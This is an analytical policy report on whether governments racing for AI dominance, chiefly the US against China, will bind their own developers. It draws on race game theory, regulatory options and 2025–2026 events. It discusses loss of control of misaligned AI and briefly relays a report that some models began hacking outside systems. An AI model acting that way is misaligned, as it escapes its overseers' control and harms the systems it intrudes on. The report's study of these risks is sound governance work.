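# Will governments racing for AI dominance restrain their own AI developers?

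## The question, the actors and the kinds of limits

Governments regulate artificial intelligence (AI), as they do medicines and aircraft, but they also compete over it. Companies in the United States and China build nearly all frontier models, the general-purpose AI systems that are among the most capable in existence. Researchers who worry about these models, and the heads of some companies that build them, want limits that only a government could make binding. Officials in both countries, meanwhile, treat leadership in AI as a source of national power.

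The American government openly takes the second attitude. The Trump administration's 2025 programme for the industry, *America's AI Action Plan*, begins with a "race to achieve global dominance", and the home page of *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, a federal website, carries the line "America is in a race for Super Intelligence. We intend to win it." (President Donald Trump has ordered federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" in place of "AI".) Race framing here means talking about AI as a contest between states that one of them will win, so that speed becomes a national interest.

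### The claim

The pessimistic view is that a government whose leaders believe they are in an AI race will not impose, or will not enforce, limits that slow the country's own developers. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the legal scholar Abiri (2025) calls the belief behind this reluctance the "Regulation Sacrifice". Officials who hold it value every extra month of speed above any safety that oversight could provide. Abiri thinks the belief is false but has become a dominant way of making policy.

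In this report, restraint means a binding limit that a government places on its own AI developers, from a duty to test models to a halt in training. A ban on selling chips to a rival country doesn't count, and a racing government would want one anyway. Enforcement matters as well as legislation, because a law doesn't slow developers if there are no staff to enforce it. Rules that developers would have followed anyway don't show whether a racing government will restrain them. The question depends on what leaders believe about the race, so it could apply even if nobody can actually win.

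The claim matters most for the danger of misaligned AI that people cannot control. Misalignment means that an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend, and loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop such a system. Developers train a frontier model on data instead of writing out its behaviour line by line, and they cannot yet reliably check what goals the training has produced. Events in 2026 made this danger less hypothetical. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, relays a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

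Most proposals for reducing that danger rely on compulsion. If one company spends three extra months checking a model for hidden goals, only that company is delayed, while a less careful competitor ships first and may build the dangerous system anyway. Licensing, mandatory tests, limits on training and pauses all address this by binding every company at once, which requires a government. But a government may regard its leading companies as domestic champions, firms whose success it treats as part of national power, and so count their three-month delay as its own loss. It then has the same reason to hurry as the companies it is supposed to restrain, and no higher authority is ready to enforce the rules in its place.

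### The developers and the bodies over them

The main American developers are OpenAI (which makes the GPT models), Anthropic (Claude), Google (Gemini), Meta (Muse) and Elon Musk's xAI (Grok). Microsoft also builds models, and Nvidia designs the chips that most of the others depend on. DeepSeek is the best-known Chinese developer, and its competitors include Alibaba and Moonshot. According to Axios' *The 3 big conflicts in AI race against China*, the Commerce Department estimated in spring 2026 that DeepSeek's V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier. Much of the argument about restraint is over how many months of this lead a safety rule would use up.

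Eight bodies could do the restraining:

- The White House directs federal agencies by executive order. Since October 2026 it has had a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate policy. According to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026), its four leaders are the director of national intelligence, the chair of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's technology chief and the head of federal personnel, and Trump's first stated task for them is keeping America in the lead.
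- The Commerce Department administers export controls, the rules that require a government licence before a company transfers certain technology to foreigners.
- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small division of Commerce, tests frontier models. The administration has recently renamed it, with "Super Intelligence" in the title. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). In October the administration was planning to move three of its senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026).
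- The Pentagon buys AI and sets the terms on which the armed forces use it, which makes it more a customer of the developers than a regulator.
- Congress alone can pass a federal statute that binds every developer. In mid-September 2026 Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, described it as divided and inactive on the subject. Since the November midterms, the lawyers behind WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) expect more congressional oversight, though hearings and document requests are some way short of a limit.
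- US states can legislate for companies that do business there, unless Washington resorts to preemption, federal action that overrides or blocks state law.
- The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act and can demand information, evaluate models and seek fines.
- The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, requires security assessments and registration before companies offer many generative AI services to the public.

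The EU is a relatively weak test of whether governments will restrain their own AI developers, because most of the companies that its AI Office supervises are American, and a government gives up little in a race by slowing another country's leading companies. Even so, the European Parliament agreed in May 2026 to weaken and delay parts of the EU's AI rules, which Axios attributes partly to Europe's wish to attract start-ups and gain access to the most advanced models.

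### A ladder of limits

"Regulation" covers measures of very different severity. It helps to arrange them by how far they reach into a developer's work.

1. Disclosure. The developer must report how it tests its models and manages their risks. California and New York have laws of this type, and in May 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic came out for a similar bill in Illinois, SB 315. The reports take staff time and may cause embarrassment, but they rarely move a release date.
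2. Testing before release. An outside evaluator examines the model while the developer can still change it. Google, Microsoft and xAI have agreed to give CAISI early versions of their models, according to giga.law's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. Under a June 2026 executive order the government asks companies for previews of powerful new models, as CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026) describes. This is testing by consent.
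3. Conditions on release. The government can delay a model, confine it to approved customers or forbid it. A licence is the formal version. An informal one is de facto licensing, in which developers need official approval although no statute requires it.
4. Rules on internal use. Developers put new models to work inside the company, writing code and running experiments, before any customer sees them. A rule at this level might require monitoring, or restrict which systems the model can reach.
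5. Limits on training. The government caps the computing power that goes into a model, or demands proof of safety before a large training run begins. The EU's AI Act approaches this level without reaching it: a developer that uses more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train a model takes on extra duties, but may go ahead and train it.
6. A halt. Developers stop building more capable models, for a fixed time or until they meet some condition.

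The order is only rough, since a year's ban on releasing one model would cost its maker far more than a training cap set above anything it planned to build. Severity also depends on whether a rule is binding, which is hard to judge for the American testing arrangements. The White House finalised its framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but had not released it when CBS News reported on it in September (*White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) regards the result as de facto licensing and notes that outsiders still cannot tell which models it covers.

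A government or company can accept one of these limits and refuse another. IBM's privacy chief, Christina Montgomery, told a Senate hearing in 2023 that Congress should regulate particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself. In effect, she was offering to accept rules on deployment if Congress left development unregulated. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of the 2023–2024 Senate hearings, places her testimony under the heading of "AI nationalism".

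The Trump administration made a similar split in September 2026. Around the middle of the month, Trump told reporters that whoever wins with AI wins, two days after Anthropic's Dario Amodei, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Musk had asked the industry to slow down (Stanciuc 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). On 29 September he presided over the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed. The companies promised four layers of scrutiny: internal controls on their models, an internal team that checks the controls, an independent outside evaluator, and an independent board committee to which the others report. The controls apply during training as well as after deployment, so on paper the accord reaches well up the ladder. But it is a voluntary promise by companies, and the claim is about restraint by governments.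 Trump called the accord "morally binding", and by November his administration had not said how it would monitor the companies, as ABC News reported. Amodei called the accord only a start, while Trump's adviser David Sacks took it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility.

### Misuse and loss of control

Most discussion of AI safety mixes two risks. Misuse is harm caused by people who deliberately use an AI system for purposes such as hacking or making a weapon. Loss of control can occur without a malicious user. The text of the accord also mixes the two. According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026), the internal controls cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and also aim to stop models from hacking or accessing technical systems in unintended ways.

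A race affects the two kinds of limits differently. If a model is unusually good at finding flaws in software, a racing government has its own reasons to keep it from foreign hackers. The government can do so with export controls or a restricted release while the developer continues training the successor, and its own agencies may keep their access. Limits on misuse and foreign access can therefore be compatible with race framing, and sometimes they are part of the race.

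If the same model has goals that its developers did not intend, keeping it from foreigners and vetting customers won't help. The trouble may start before release, while the company is using the model to write code for the next one. A rule to prevent this would have to govern internal use or training, where rules slow developers most. So the limits high on the ladder do the most to prevent loss of control, but a government in a race also has the most reason to refuse them. This makes the claim worrying even for someone who expects governments to regulate AI quite a lot.

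It also affects how to interpret particular cases. When the Commerce Department used export controls in June 2026 to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, it restrained a domestic champion. How much we can learn from the episode about loss of control depends on what officials feared and what the company could still do in-house.

### What would count as evidence

A single burdensome, binding limit on one domestic champion would refute the literal claim that governments racing for AI dominance will not restrain their own developers. The more interesting claim is the weaker one that governments in a race restrain their developers less than they otherwise would, and that the gap is larger for limits higher on the ladder.

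That is a comparison with a world nobody can observe, and a missing law is weak evidence by itself because governments leave industries unregulated for many reasons. Congress failed for years to pass a general privacy law, and that failure can be explained without a foreign rival. A refusal to regulate supports the claim when officials cite the rival as their reason and the companies' own lobbying cannot explain it. Loosening a limit as the rival caught up would be stronger evidence. Passing rules without providing enough staff to enforce them also counts.

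The refusal of September 2026 is unusually good evidence because companies normally resist regulation, but here the heads of three leading developers asked to go slower and the president declined. Three chief executives don't represent the whole industry, though, and ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) records disagreement over a coordinated slowdown. Trump and his allies also dismissed the warnings as overblown or self-serving, according to Garekar, and anyone who believed that would refuse a slowdown even without a rival. Trump insisted that he was not downplaying the risk, as ABC News' *OpenAI CEO calls for AI pacing* (2026) reported. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI wanted America and China to pace development together, but neither Trump nor Xi seemed interested, according to Forlini's *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026). That would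 be reciprocal restraint, which a state adopts on condition that its rival does the same. Unilateral restraint, which a state adopts alone, is harder for a government in a race. The episode is decent evidence that a halt is out of reach for now, but much weaker evidence about testing or release rules.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent may have been more revealing in May, when he told CNBC that the United States and China would set up some form of protocol on AI safety, and that this was possible only because the United States held the lead. If officials reason this way, their willingness to accept limits will shrink along with the lead, which is only eight months.

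Evidence against the claim would be a binding limit that delayed a developer or cost it money, and that the government kept in place after the developer objected. The evidence would be stronger if the rival had not matched the limit and if the limit was meant to prevent loss of control. Few real cases will have all of these features, so the cases need grading. Speeches should count for little in either direction, because a delayed release or a fine is harder to fake.

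Several mechanisms could lead a government to refuse to restrain its AI developers, and they can operate together. A state that fears falling behind may accept risks it would reject if it had no rival. Politicians and companies may cite the rival to oppose rules they dislike for other reasons. A government may give its regulators the job of promoting the industry they oversee. A national security exemption, which excludes military, defence or intelligence uses from a law, may leave some of the most dangerous work without any limits. Where a state buys, owns or builds the AI itself, it would have to restrain its own project.

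## Why a state in a race may accept more risk than it would alone

Government leaders can know that an AI system might escape control, badly want to avoid that, and still hurry. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) explain why with a model simple enough to work through by hand. Their model describes rival development teams, and later writers have applied it to states.

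### The model

Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and picks a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (every precaution). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. Only the winner switches its AI on. That AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

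Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster caused by any team at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity, the loss a team feels when somebody else wins safely. A team with enmity 0 doesn't mind who builds the AI, while a team with enmity 1 finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) adapt the model to states in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*. They point out that enmity can be high because the states are already bitter rivals, or because the technology is so powerful that coming second would be dangerous in itself. They presume that Washington would have taken fewer risks over the atomic bomb if its competitor had been Britain instead of Germany.

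In the model, a team without competitors would choose full safety because it gains nothing by finishing sooner, so all the risk comes from the race.

Armstrong and colleagues find that lower enmity always makes the race safer, and that extra teams usually make it more dangerous. More information about capabilities can also raise the risk. Suppose that enmity is 1 and that a team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 2. With two teams, the paper's formulas give a disaster risk of zero when no team knows any capability, even its own, 33% when each team knows only its own, and 42% when every team knows every team's capability. With five teams, the risks in the same three cases are 60%, 67% and 67%.

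Knowledge hurts because some teams learn that they need to gamble. When each team knows only its own capability, the weak ones gamble, and a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too. When every capability is public, a strong team will gamble as well if it sees a close second. (At lower enmity the order can flip, so that public knowledge is safer than private.)

### Two states and a lead of 0.2

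Suppose two states know each other's capability and one is 0.2 ahead. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can overtake only by choosing a safety level more than 0.2 lower. Overtaking is then worth about *s* − 0.2 to the follower, which is its chance of avoiding a disaster. Accepting second place is worth *s*(1 − *e*), where *e* is enmity. The two are equal when *s* is 0.2 divided by *e*. If the leader chose a higher safety level, the follower would gain by overtaking. So the leader's safety level is its lead divided by enmity, capped at 1.

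| Enmity | Leader's safety | Disaster risk | Follower's payoff in the race | Follower's payoff if both take every precaution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 80% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0% | 0.8 | 0.8 |

These are the safest equilibria. But a follower that expects to lose anyway gives up nothing by being reckless, and if it drops all its precautions, the leader has to cut its own further to stay ahead. At an enmity of 0.5, that would push the risk back up to 80%.

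The last two columns bear on reciprocal restraint. At enmity 0.5, a deal in which each state takes every precaution raises the follower's payoff from 0.2 to 0.5 and the leader's from 0.4 to 1. At enmity 1 the follower gains nothing from the deal, because losing a safe race is as bad for it as a catastrophe. It would need some other benefit to sign. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models such an exchange, in which the follower gives up one technology and the leader shares discoveries in others. It finds that this kind of pact can sometimes be self-enforcing, depending partly on the size of the gap between the two states.

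A safety rule can lose a government its lead. Suppose the leading state makes its developers work at a safety level of 0.5 and the rival has no such rule. At enmity 1, the follower now wins by choosing a level just under 0.3. The risk of disaster falls from 80% to about 70%, but the government that made the rule has given up a one-in-five chance of a safe victory and gained nothing it values. At enmity 0.5, the follower again wins at just under 0.3, and the risk rises from 60% to about 70%. A rule set at 0.4 would not have hurt the leading state in this second case, but only because its developers would have taken those precautions anyway.

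If the rival adopts the same safety floor of 0.5, the follower can no longer go below it, so the leader can raise its own safety to 0.7 and still finish first. Risk drops to 30% at either level of enmity. The floor is therefore attractive if both states adopt it, though self-defeating if only one does.

These percentages aren't forecasts, and they depend on the ratio of the lead to the time that full precautions would take. A lead of 0.2 means that full precautions would take five times as long as the lead, or 40 months given America's estimated lead of eight months. If they took only eight months, the lead would be 1 and the leader would run no risk. Much of the disagreement about racing is about this ratio, and nobody can say how long full precautions would take while researchers lack a reliable way to check an AI model's goals.

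### Testing the assumptions

Safety work doesn't always slow developers down. Some of it also makes a product easier to sell, since customers don't want an AI that ignores instructions. Safety and speed conflict mainly under stricter limits, so the race model helps explain why a government would refuse a pause but explains little about why it would refuse disclosure rules.

The assumption that the state with the highest score always wins matters more. In the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, a higher score raises a state's chance of finishing first but doesn't guarantee it. They call the strength of that link decisiveness. When it is very high, their results match those of Armstrong and colleagues. As it falls towards zero, states stop taking risks, because cutting corners barely improves their chance of winning.

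Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the point with the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists were still publishing key results on fission. Once the estimates narrowed and success looked likely, the US government greatly increased funding and gave safety a smaller share of it. A government's belief that the AI race has a finish line can raise the danger even if there isn't one. They warned against hype for this reason, though their example of it, the excitement over large language models in 2023, now looks poorly chosen.

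In their version, making capabilities public is safer than keeping them private unless the race is highly decisive. Their historical case for openness is the missile race of the late 1950s. The US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of intercontinental missiles as early as 1959, and the United States rushed to build its own. By 1961 the United States had 40 and the Soviet Union had four. The example fits the model only loosely, since much of that race was about numbers of missiles, but it shows a leader behaving like a laggard because it misjudged its rival.

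A state may gamble even when a disaster would hit everyone. In *Racing to the Precipice*, a disaster gives every team 0, and this shared harm makes the race worse. If a rival's disaster instead left the loser with half the value of a victory, the leader's equilibrium safety at enmity 1 and a lead of 0.2 would rise from 0.2 to about 0.47. The follower would have less to fear from coming second, and so less reason to rush. When a reckless rival can destroy everyone, standing aside offers no protection, and a state may feel it might as well take the gamble itself. Some other models confine the damage. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), a disaster wipes out the gains of only those who took the risk.

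The original model also assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster, but with advanced AI the runner-up may be running dangerous systems too. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the more the loser's conduct contributes to the overall risk, the less both sides invest in safety, because each gets only part of the benefit of its own investment.

The most hopeful amendment lets competitors watch each other and change speed as they go. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms and a safety threshold, such as the state of alignment research, that rises at a steady rate. Whenever the more advanced firm is above the threshold, both firms face a continuing risk of a disaster that permanently ends their profits. If that risk is low, the only equilibrium is racing. If it is high, the only equilibrium is pacing, in which the leader pauses until safety research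 or its rival catches up. At intermediate levels, either can be an equilibrium. The firms care only about their own profits, and Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier if the firms also counted the losses to society, as a government presumably does. They think the results might apply to the United States and China.

Pacing gets harder when competitors hide their newest systems before release, because one that cheats can build a larger lead before anyone responds. Disclosure of internal models is therefore more valuable than its modest place on the ladder suggests, provided that both the rival and the home regulator can see it.

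Trust matters as much as visibility. At Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) starts from that remark and models a race in which each side suspects the other will never stop. In its model, if trust is low, every equilibrium leads to certain disaster, even when both sides are in fact reasonable. With intermediate trust, the two sides could either stop immediately or race to disaster. When trust is high, two reasonable competitors rarely race forever.

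These arguments are theoretical, and there is little direct evidence of how people behave in such races. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes one test, in which pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, neither the level of danger nor participants' taste for risk had a measurable effect. Raising the maximum chance of disaster from 60% to 90% made no significant difference. Early habits, the opponent's moves and the fear of falling behind explained the unsafe choices better. Governments may not behave like volunteers in a laboratory game, but the result is evidence against the idea that competitors will slow down by themselves once the danger is large enough.

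### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma

Katzke, of the research group Convergence Analysis, and Futerman, of Oxford, attack the case for racing from inside. In Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, the target is the proposal that America should race to build superintelligence, AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Its advocates have to assume that the first state to get there gains a decisive military advantage, one that would defeat even a nuclear deterrent. They also have to assume that states are rational and understand this. Katzke and Futerman grant both assumptions and argue that the race is then self-defeating:

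- A rival that understands the stakes would see the project as a threat to its survival, and might attack the data centres before the work was finished. The racing state could escape this only if the rival didn't know what was at stake (in which case there is no race), if it could hide an enormous project, or if the rival thought it could win. A rival that expects to win is close behind, so the leader has no spare months for safety.
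- To beat every other military and every other AI system, a superintelligence would have to improve extremely fast. That is also the situation in which methods of control are least likely to keep up.
- Whoever controlled the system would have the same decisive advantage over their own country's institutions. An American victory could therefore end the liberal democracy it was supposed to protect.

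From this they conclude that states face a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, racing is each side's best choice whatever the other does, so both race and end up worse off than if both had held back. In a trust dilemma, each side prefers to hold back if the other does, and races only if it expects the other to race.

Whether trust can lead rival states to hold back depends on how much each would gain by racing alone. If mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state, a mutual race 1, racing alone 2 and holding back alone 0, a state that is sure of its rival's restraint does better by holding back too. Even a doubtful state should hold back if it puts the chance of the rival's restraint above one in nine. But if racing alone is worth 12 instead of 2, racing is better whatever the rival does. The game is then a prisoner's dilemma, and more trust will not make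 restraint the better choice.

So the type of dilemma depends on the payoff leaders expect from racing while the rival holds back. Katzke and Futerman think that payoff is low because of the three dangers. An official who expects the AI to stay under control, and doubts that the rival would attack, will think it is high.

One of Katzke and Futerman's examples shows how much trust restraint can require. In it, American leaders see a 10% chance that building superintelligence ends in loss of control, and a 20% chance that China will build it if they don't. If they regard Chinese dominance as at least as bad as loss of control, they will build, because 10% is less than 20%. They would hold back only if they were more than 90% confident that China would too. That threshold is much higher than one in nine because the example leaves out war and the concentration of power at home. Katzke and Futerman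 say that verification of a treaty could be far from perfect and still work. They are right if leaders take all three dangers seriously, but wrong if leaders consider only the 10% chance of losing control.

The argument is also limited to a race for superintelligence, and Katzke and Futerman accept that a state could pursue a general technological lead without joining that race. The two goals are hard to separate in practice because companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind openly aim to build AI that outperforms people at most cognitive tasks, as Barnett and Scher observe in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025). The argument also depends on leaders being well informed. A president who thinks the warnings are overblown won't see himself as being in a trust dilemma, however strong the logic.

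### Three ways to lose

In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (October 2026), Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung warn that a state in such a race risks being overtaken, triggering a war and losing control. Being overtaken is a risk because at most one side can win, and it may not be the United States.

Rendall and colleagues make a more careful case about war than Katzke and Futerman do. They argue that governments can't count AI capabilities as they can count missiles by satellite, so both sides might enter a crisis expecting to win. Military automation would leave less time to think. A state might also be quick to fire if it feared, even wrongly, that a rival's AI could locate its submarines or stop its missiles. But Rendall and colleagues doubt that a state would readily launch a preventive war, since both leading AI powers have nuclear weapons and policymakers tend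 to regard superintelligence as science fiction. They think this complacency reduces the risk of war but also leads governments to underestimate the danger of AI that nobody controls.

On loss of control, they argue that a race shortens the time available for alignment research, draws money and people away from it, and makes cooperation on it harder. Secrecy would also restrict public debate about the risks. They say a race makes misaligned superintelligence more likely, as the formal models also predict, but they don't claim to know how likely it is.

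### The rival without scruples

The racers' best reply is that restraint lets whoever cares least about safety win. The worked example gives this some support, since the unmatched floor of 0.5 let the follower win. Emery-Xu and colleagues also give it some support. They assume that some governments mind a disaster less than others, and that autocracies will tend to mind less. They find that a democracy takes less care when it races an autocracy than when it races another democracy.

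Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a more ambitious version of the reply in 2024, which Rendall and colleagues discuss. He argued that a healthy lead gives America time it can "cash in" to get safety right. A wider lead also reduces risk in the basic model. At enmity 1, widening it from 0.2 to 0.6 would halve the risk, from 80% to 40%.

But the leader gets that benefit only if it uses its lead to be more cautious. Rendall and colleagues doubt that this would happen under an administration that has announced its pursuit of dominance and shown little concern for whether superintelligence would be aligned. Widening the lead can also backfire. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) finds that if two states are very hostile and the laggard is fairly capable, the laggard will cut corners in a gamble for the advantage, and the shared risk would fall if it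 caught up. When the lead is small, the reply also loses much of its moral force. At enmity 1, the scrupulous leader that keeps racing runs an 80% risk of disaster, more than the 70% that its rival would run after overtaking the safety floor.

Rendall and colleagues suggest that the leader could be cautious without slowing down by giving away alignment methods, since no state wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence. This would help most if the rival was going to press ahead anyway. If the rival had been holding back, *Safety Not Guaranteed* suggests that a partial improvement in safety could persuade it to deploy a system it had thought too dangerous, and the overall risk may not fall.

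## How the rival is used as an argument against domestic rules

Models of racing assume that leaders already believe they have a rival to beat. In Washington that belief is about nine years old, and companies that want to avoid rules have done a lot to spread it. "Attach the word China to anything and you can get it done," Samm Sacks, of the think tank New America, says in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. So a politician who cites China against a safety rule may have decided that the lost time would do too much harm, or may dislike the rule for other reasons and cite China because the argument is effective.

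### From Beijing's plan to the Action Plan

In 2017 China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. The defence contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS soon wrote in a sponsored article in *The Atlantic* that the contest over AI mattered at least as much as the space race. According to a *New Yorker* report cited by Transformer, Sam Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep pace. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

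In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg appeared before the Senate after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy had obtained data on millions of Facebook users. He warned that if America restricted technologies such as facial recognition, it would fall behind Chinese competitors. Abiri points out that his prepared notes also included the argument that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. So the China argument was already in use against privacy rules and antitrust before anyone was proposing safety rules for frontier models.

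The Biden administration treated the rivalry with China mainly as a reason to hold China back. In October 2022 it imposed broad export controls on advanced chips, a year after a national commission under Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief, had called for tighter controls and a fivefold rise in the Pentagon's AI spending. Its officials took the race very seriously, but they also accepted some light restraint at home through an executive order that made AI companies report on safety to the government.

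Trump revoked that order in January 2025, on his first day back in office. DeepSeek released its R1 model the same day, and David Sacks, then the White House's lead adviser on AI, took R1 as proof that Trump was right. Sacks said the order had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same". But R1 can't have been the reason for the repeal, which the Republican platform had promised in 2024.

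The *Action Plan* followed in July 2025. It opens by justifying the race for dominance with a prediction that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards and gain the economic and military benefits. Sacks, Marco Rubio and the science adviser Michael Kratsios signed the introduction, which calls the race America's to win. The plan tells agencies to remove rules and discourages states from writing their own. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth was blunter when he later ordered the armed forces to build AI into a range of systems, saying that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

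People in the rival country hear this language too. When the plan came out, Samm Sacks was at a conference in Shanghai, where a Chinese participant told one meeting that the plan's first line made life very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails.

### What the companies asked for

The 2024 campaign against California's SB 1047 was the first big test of the China argument against a frontier safety rule. The bill would have required developers to test their most powerful models for safety before releasing them. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI companies, paid for a website that urged Californians to contact their representatives and warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, objecting that it selected models by size and cost instead of by how risky their uses were. The China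 argument may have added to the pressure for a veto, but it wasn't the reason he gave.

In early 2025 the White House invited comments on its forthcoming AI plan. OpenAI's March submission mentioned China more than 30 times, by Transformer's count, and tied it to every proposal, including faster data centre construction and looser copyright rules for training data. OpenAI also argued that state AI laws could damage competitiveness and national security, and offered a voluntary partnership with the federal government. Google asked Washington to override state laws on frontier models. Anthropic also supported American dominance and asked the government to clear barriers to rapid deployment. But it wanted the federal government to be able to assess powerful models quickly, the only request in the three submissions that would have added much scrutiny.

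OpenAI later moved some way from this position. Its *A blueprint for a federal framework* calls for democratic decisions about frontier AI and stresses that the federal government has classified intelligence and weapons expertise that no company can match. But the blueprint still builds on the voluntary commitments and the companies' work with CAISI.

AI companies and investors have also put money behind this argument. In August 2025 Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Andreessen Horowitz launched Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political committee that can raise unlimited sums). It raised over $100 million to back candidates with a "pro-AI agenda" and oppose policies that would help China towards AI superiority. Meta set up two super PACs. It also funds the American Edge Project, which ran Facebook and television advertisements about the race while its chief executive attacked state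 AI laws. These facts come from Transformer, whose main funder has close links with Anthropic, so readers might discount its tone towards Anthropic's competitors, but the spending itself is on record.

The companies cited the fear of China when asking for nearly everything they wanted, and that fear rarely led them to ask for anything that would have cost them money. This doesn't prove bad faith, since a company can sincerely fear China and also profit when others do.

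### Does the sacrifice pay?

Abiri asks whether the "Regulation Sacrifice", giving up oversight for speed, would provide the security it is meant to. This makes sense only if a lead lasts, rules slow developers down a lot, and the faster country ends up safer. He thinks all three premises are false.

#### A lead that lasts

Abiri's main evidence on the lead is that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine per cent to two in thirteen months. The Commerce Department's estimate of an eight-month lead can be consistent with this near parity in scores, because a two per cent difference can still take months to close.

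In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) list several ways AI developers lose any particular advantage. Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. Companies release model weights that anyone can build on, as DeepSeek did with Meta's. Companies also use distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Anthropic traced more than 16 million exchanges, through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to distillation campaigns by DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax.

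Sometimes a release alone reveals enough to help a rival. OpenAI kept quiet about how it built o1, its first model to reason at length before answering, but the launch in September 2024 showed that the approach worked at scale. DeepSeek released R1 four months later.

This is good evidence that American developers can't keep any one method to themselves for long. It's weaker evidence that they can't keep their overall lead, because they have kept finding new advantages while the old ones spread. People who want speed can argue that America has to keep renewing its lead, and that a rule that slows the renewal will shrink it.

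But leakage also strengthens the case for slowing down. Suppose American developers worked at half speed for a year, making six months' progress in twelve. If Chinese developers kept their normal speed, an eight-month lead would fall to two months. Now suppose that half of Chinese progress comes from copying American methods and models, and that this half slows in step with the Americans. Chinese developers would make nine months' progress, and the lead would fall only to five months. Nobody knows the true share, but any such copying means a slowdown would reduce the lead by less than the usual calculation predicts.

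Arbel and Tokson allow one route to a lasting lead: an AI good enough to improve itself, so that its owner's advantage compounds. In May 2026 they doubted that this would happen, because returns usually diminish and hardware and electricity would become the bottlenecks. By September the possibility looked more serious. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), his essay calling for a slowdown, Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mostly because AI was helping to build its successors. If he is right, an eight-month lead now represents more progress than it did in spring. But Chinese systems may enter the same cycle eight months later. To turn a temporary lead into a permanent victory, Arbel and Tokson argue, a country would have to conquer its rival, wreck its ability to do AI research or threaten it into submission. They think officials who have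 this in mind should say so.

#### The cost of rules

Abiri argues that good rules often help innovation because they reduce uncertainty and investors favour regulated markets. He says environmental standards created the car makers Tesla and BYD rather than destroying the industry, though China's subsidies surely helped BYD too. He also cites a review which found that environmental regulation generally had small effects on competitiveness.

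The analogy works for rules low on the ladder but not for a limit on training, whose purpose is to slow development. Amodei concedes this in his essay, since he wants the delay. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability would greatly reduce the risk if developers spent it on alignment.

So a government can't reject every rule on the ground that rules cause delay, and Abiri can't defend every rule by showing that some barely reduce the lead. The effect on the lead depends on the kind of delay a rule imposes. Suppose the government requires three months of testing before each release but lets the developer train its next model in the meantime. Every release arrives three months late, so an eight-month lead in released models falls to five months and stays there, while the lead inside the laboratories doesn't change. A cap on the speed of training, however,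 reduces the lead a little more every month that it lasts.

#### The benefit to security

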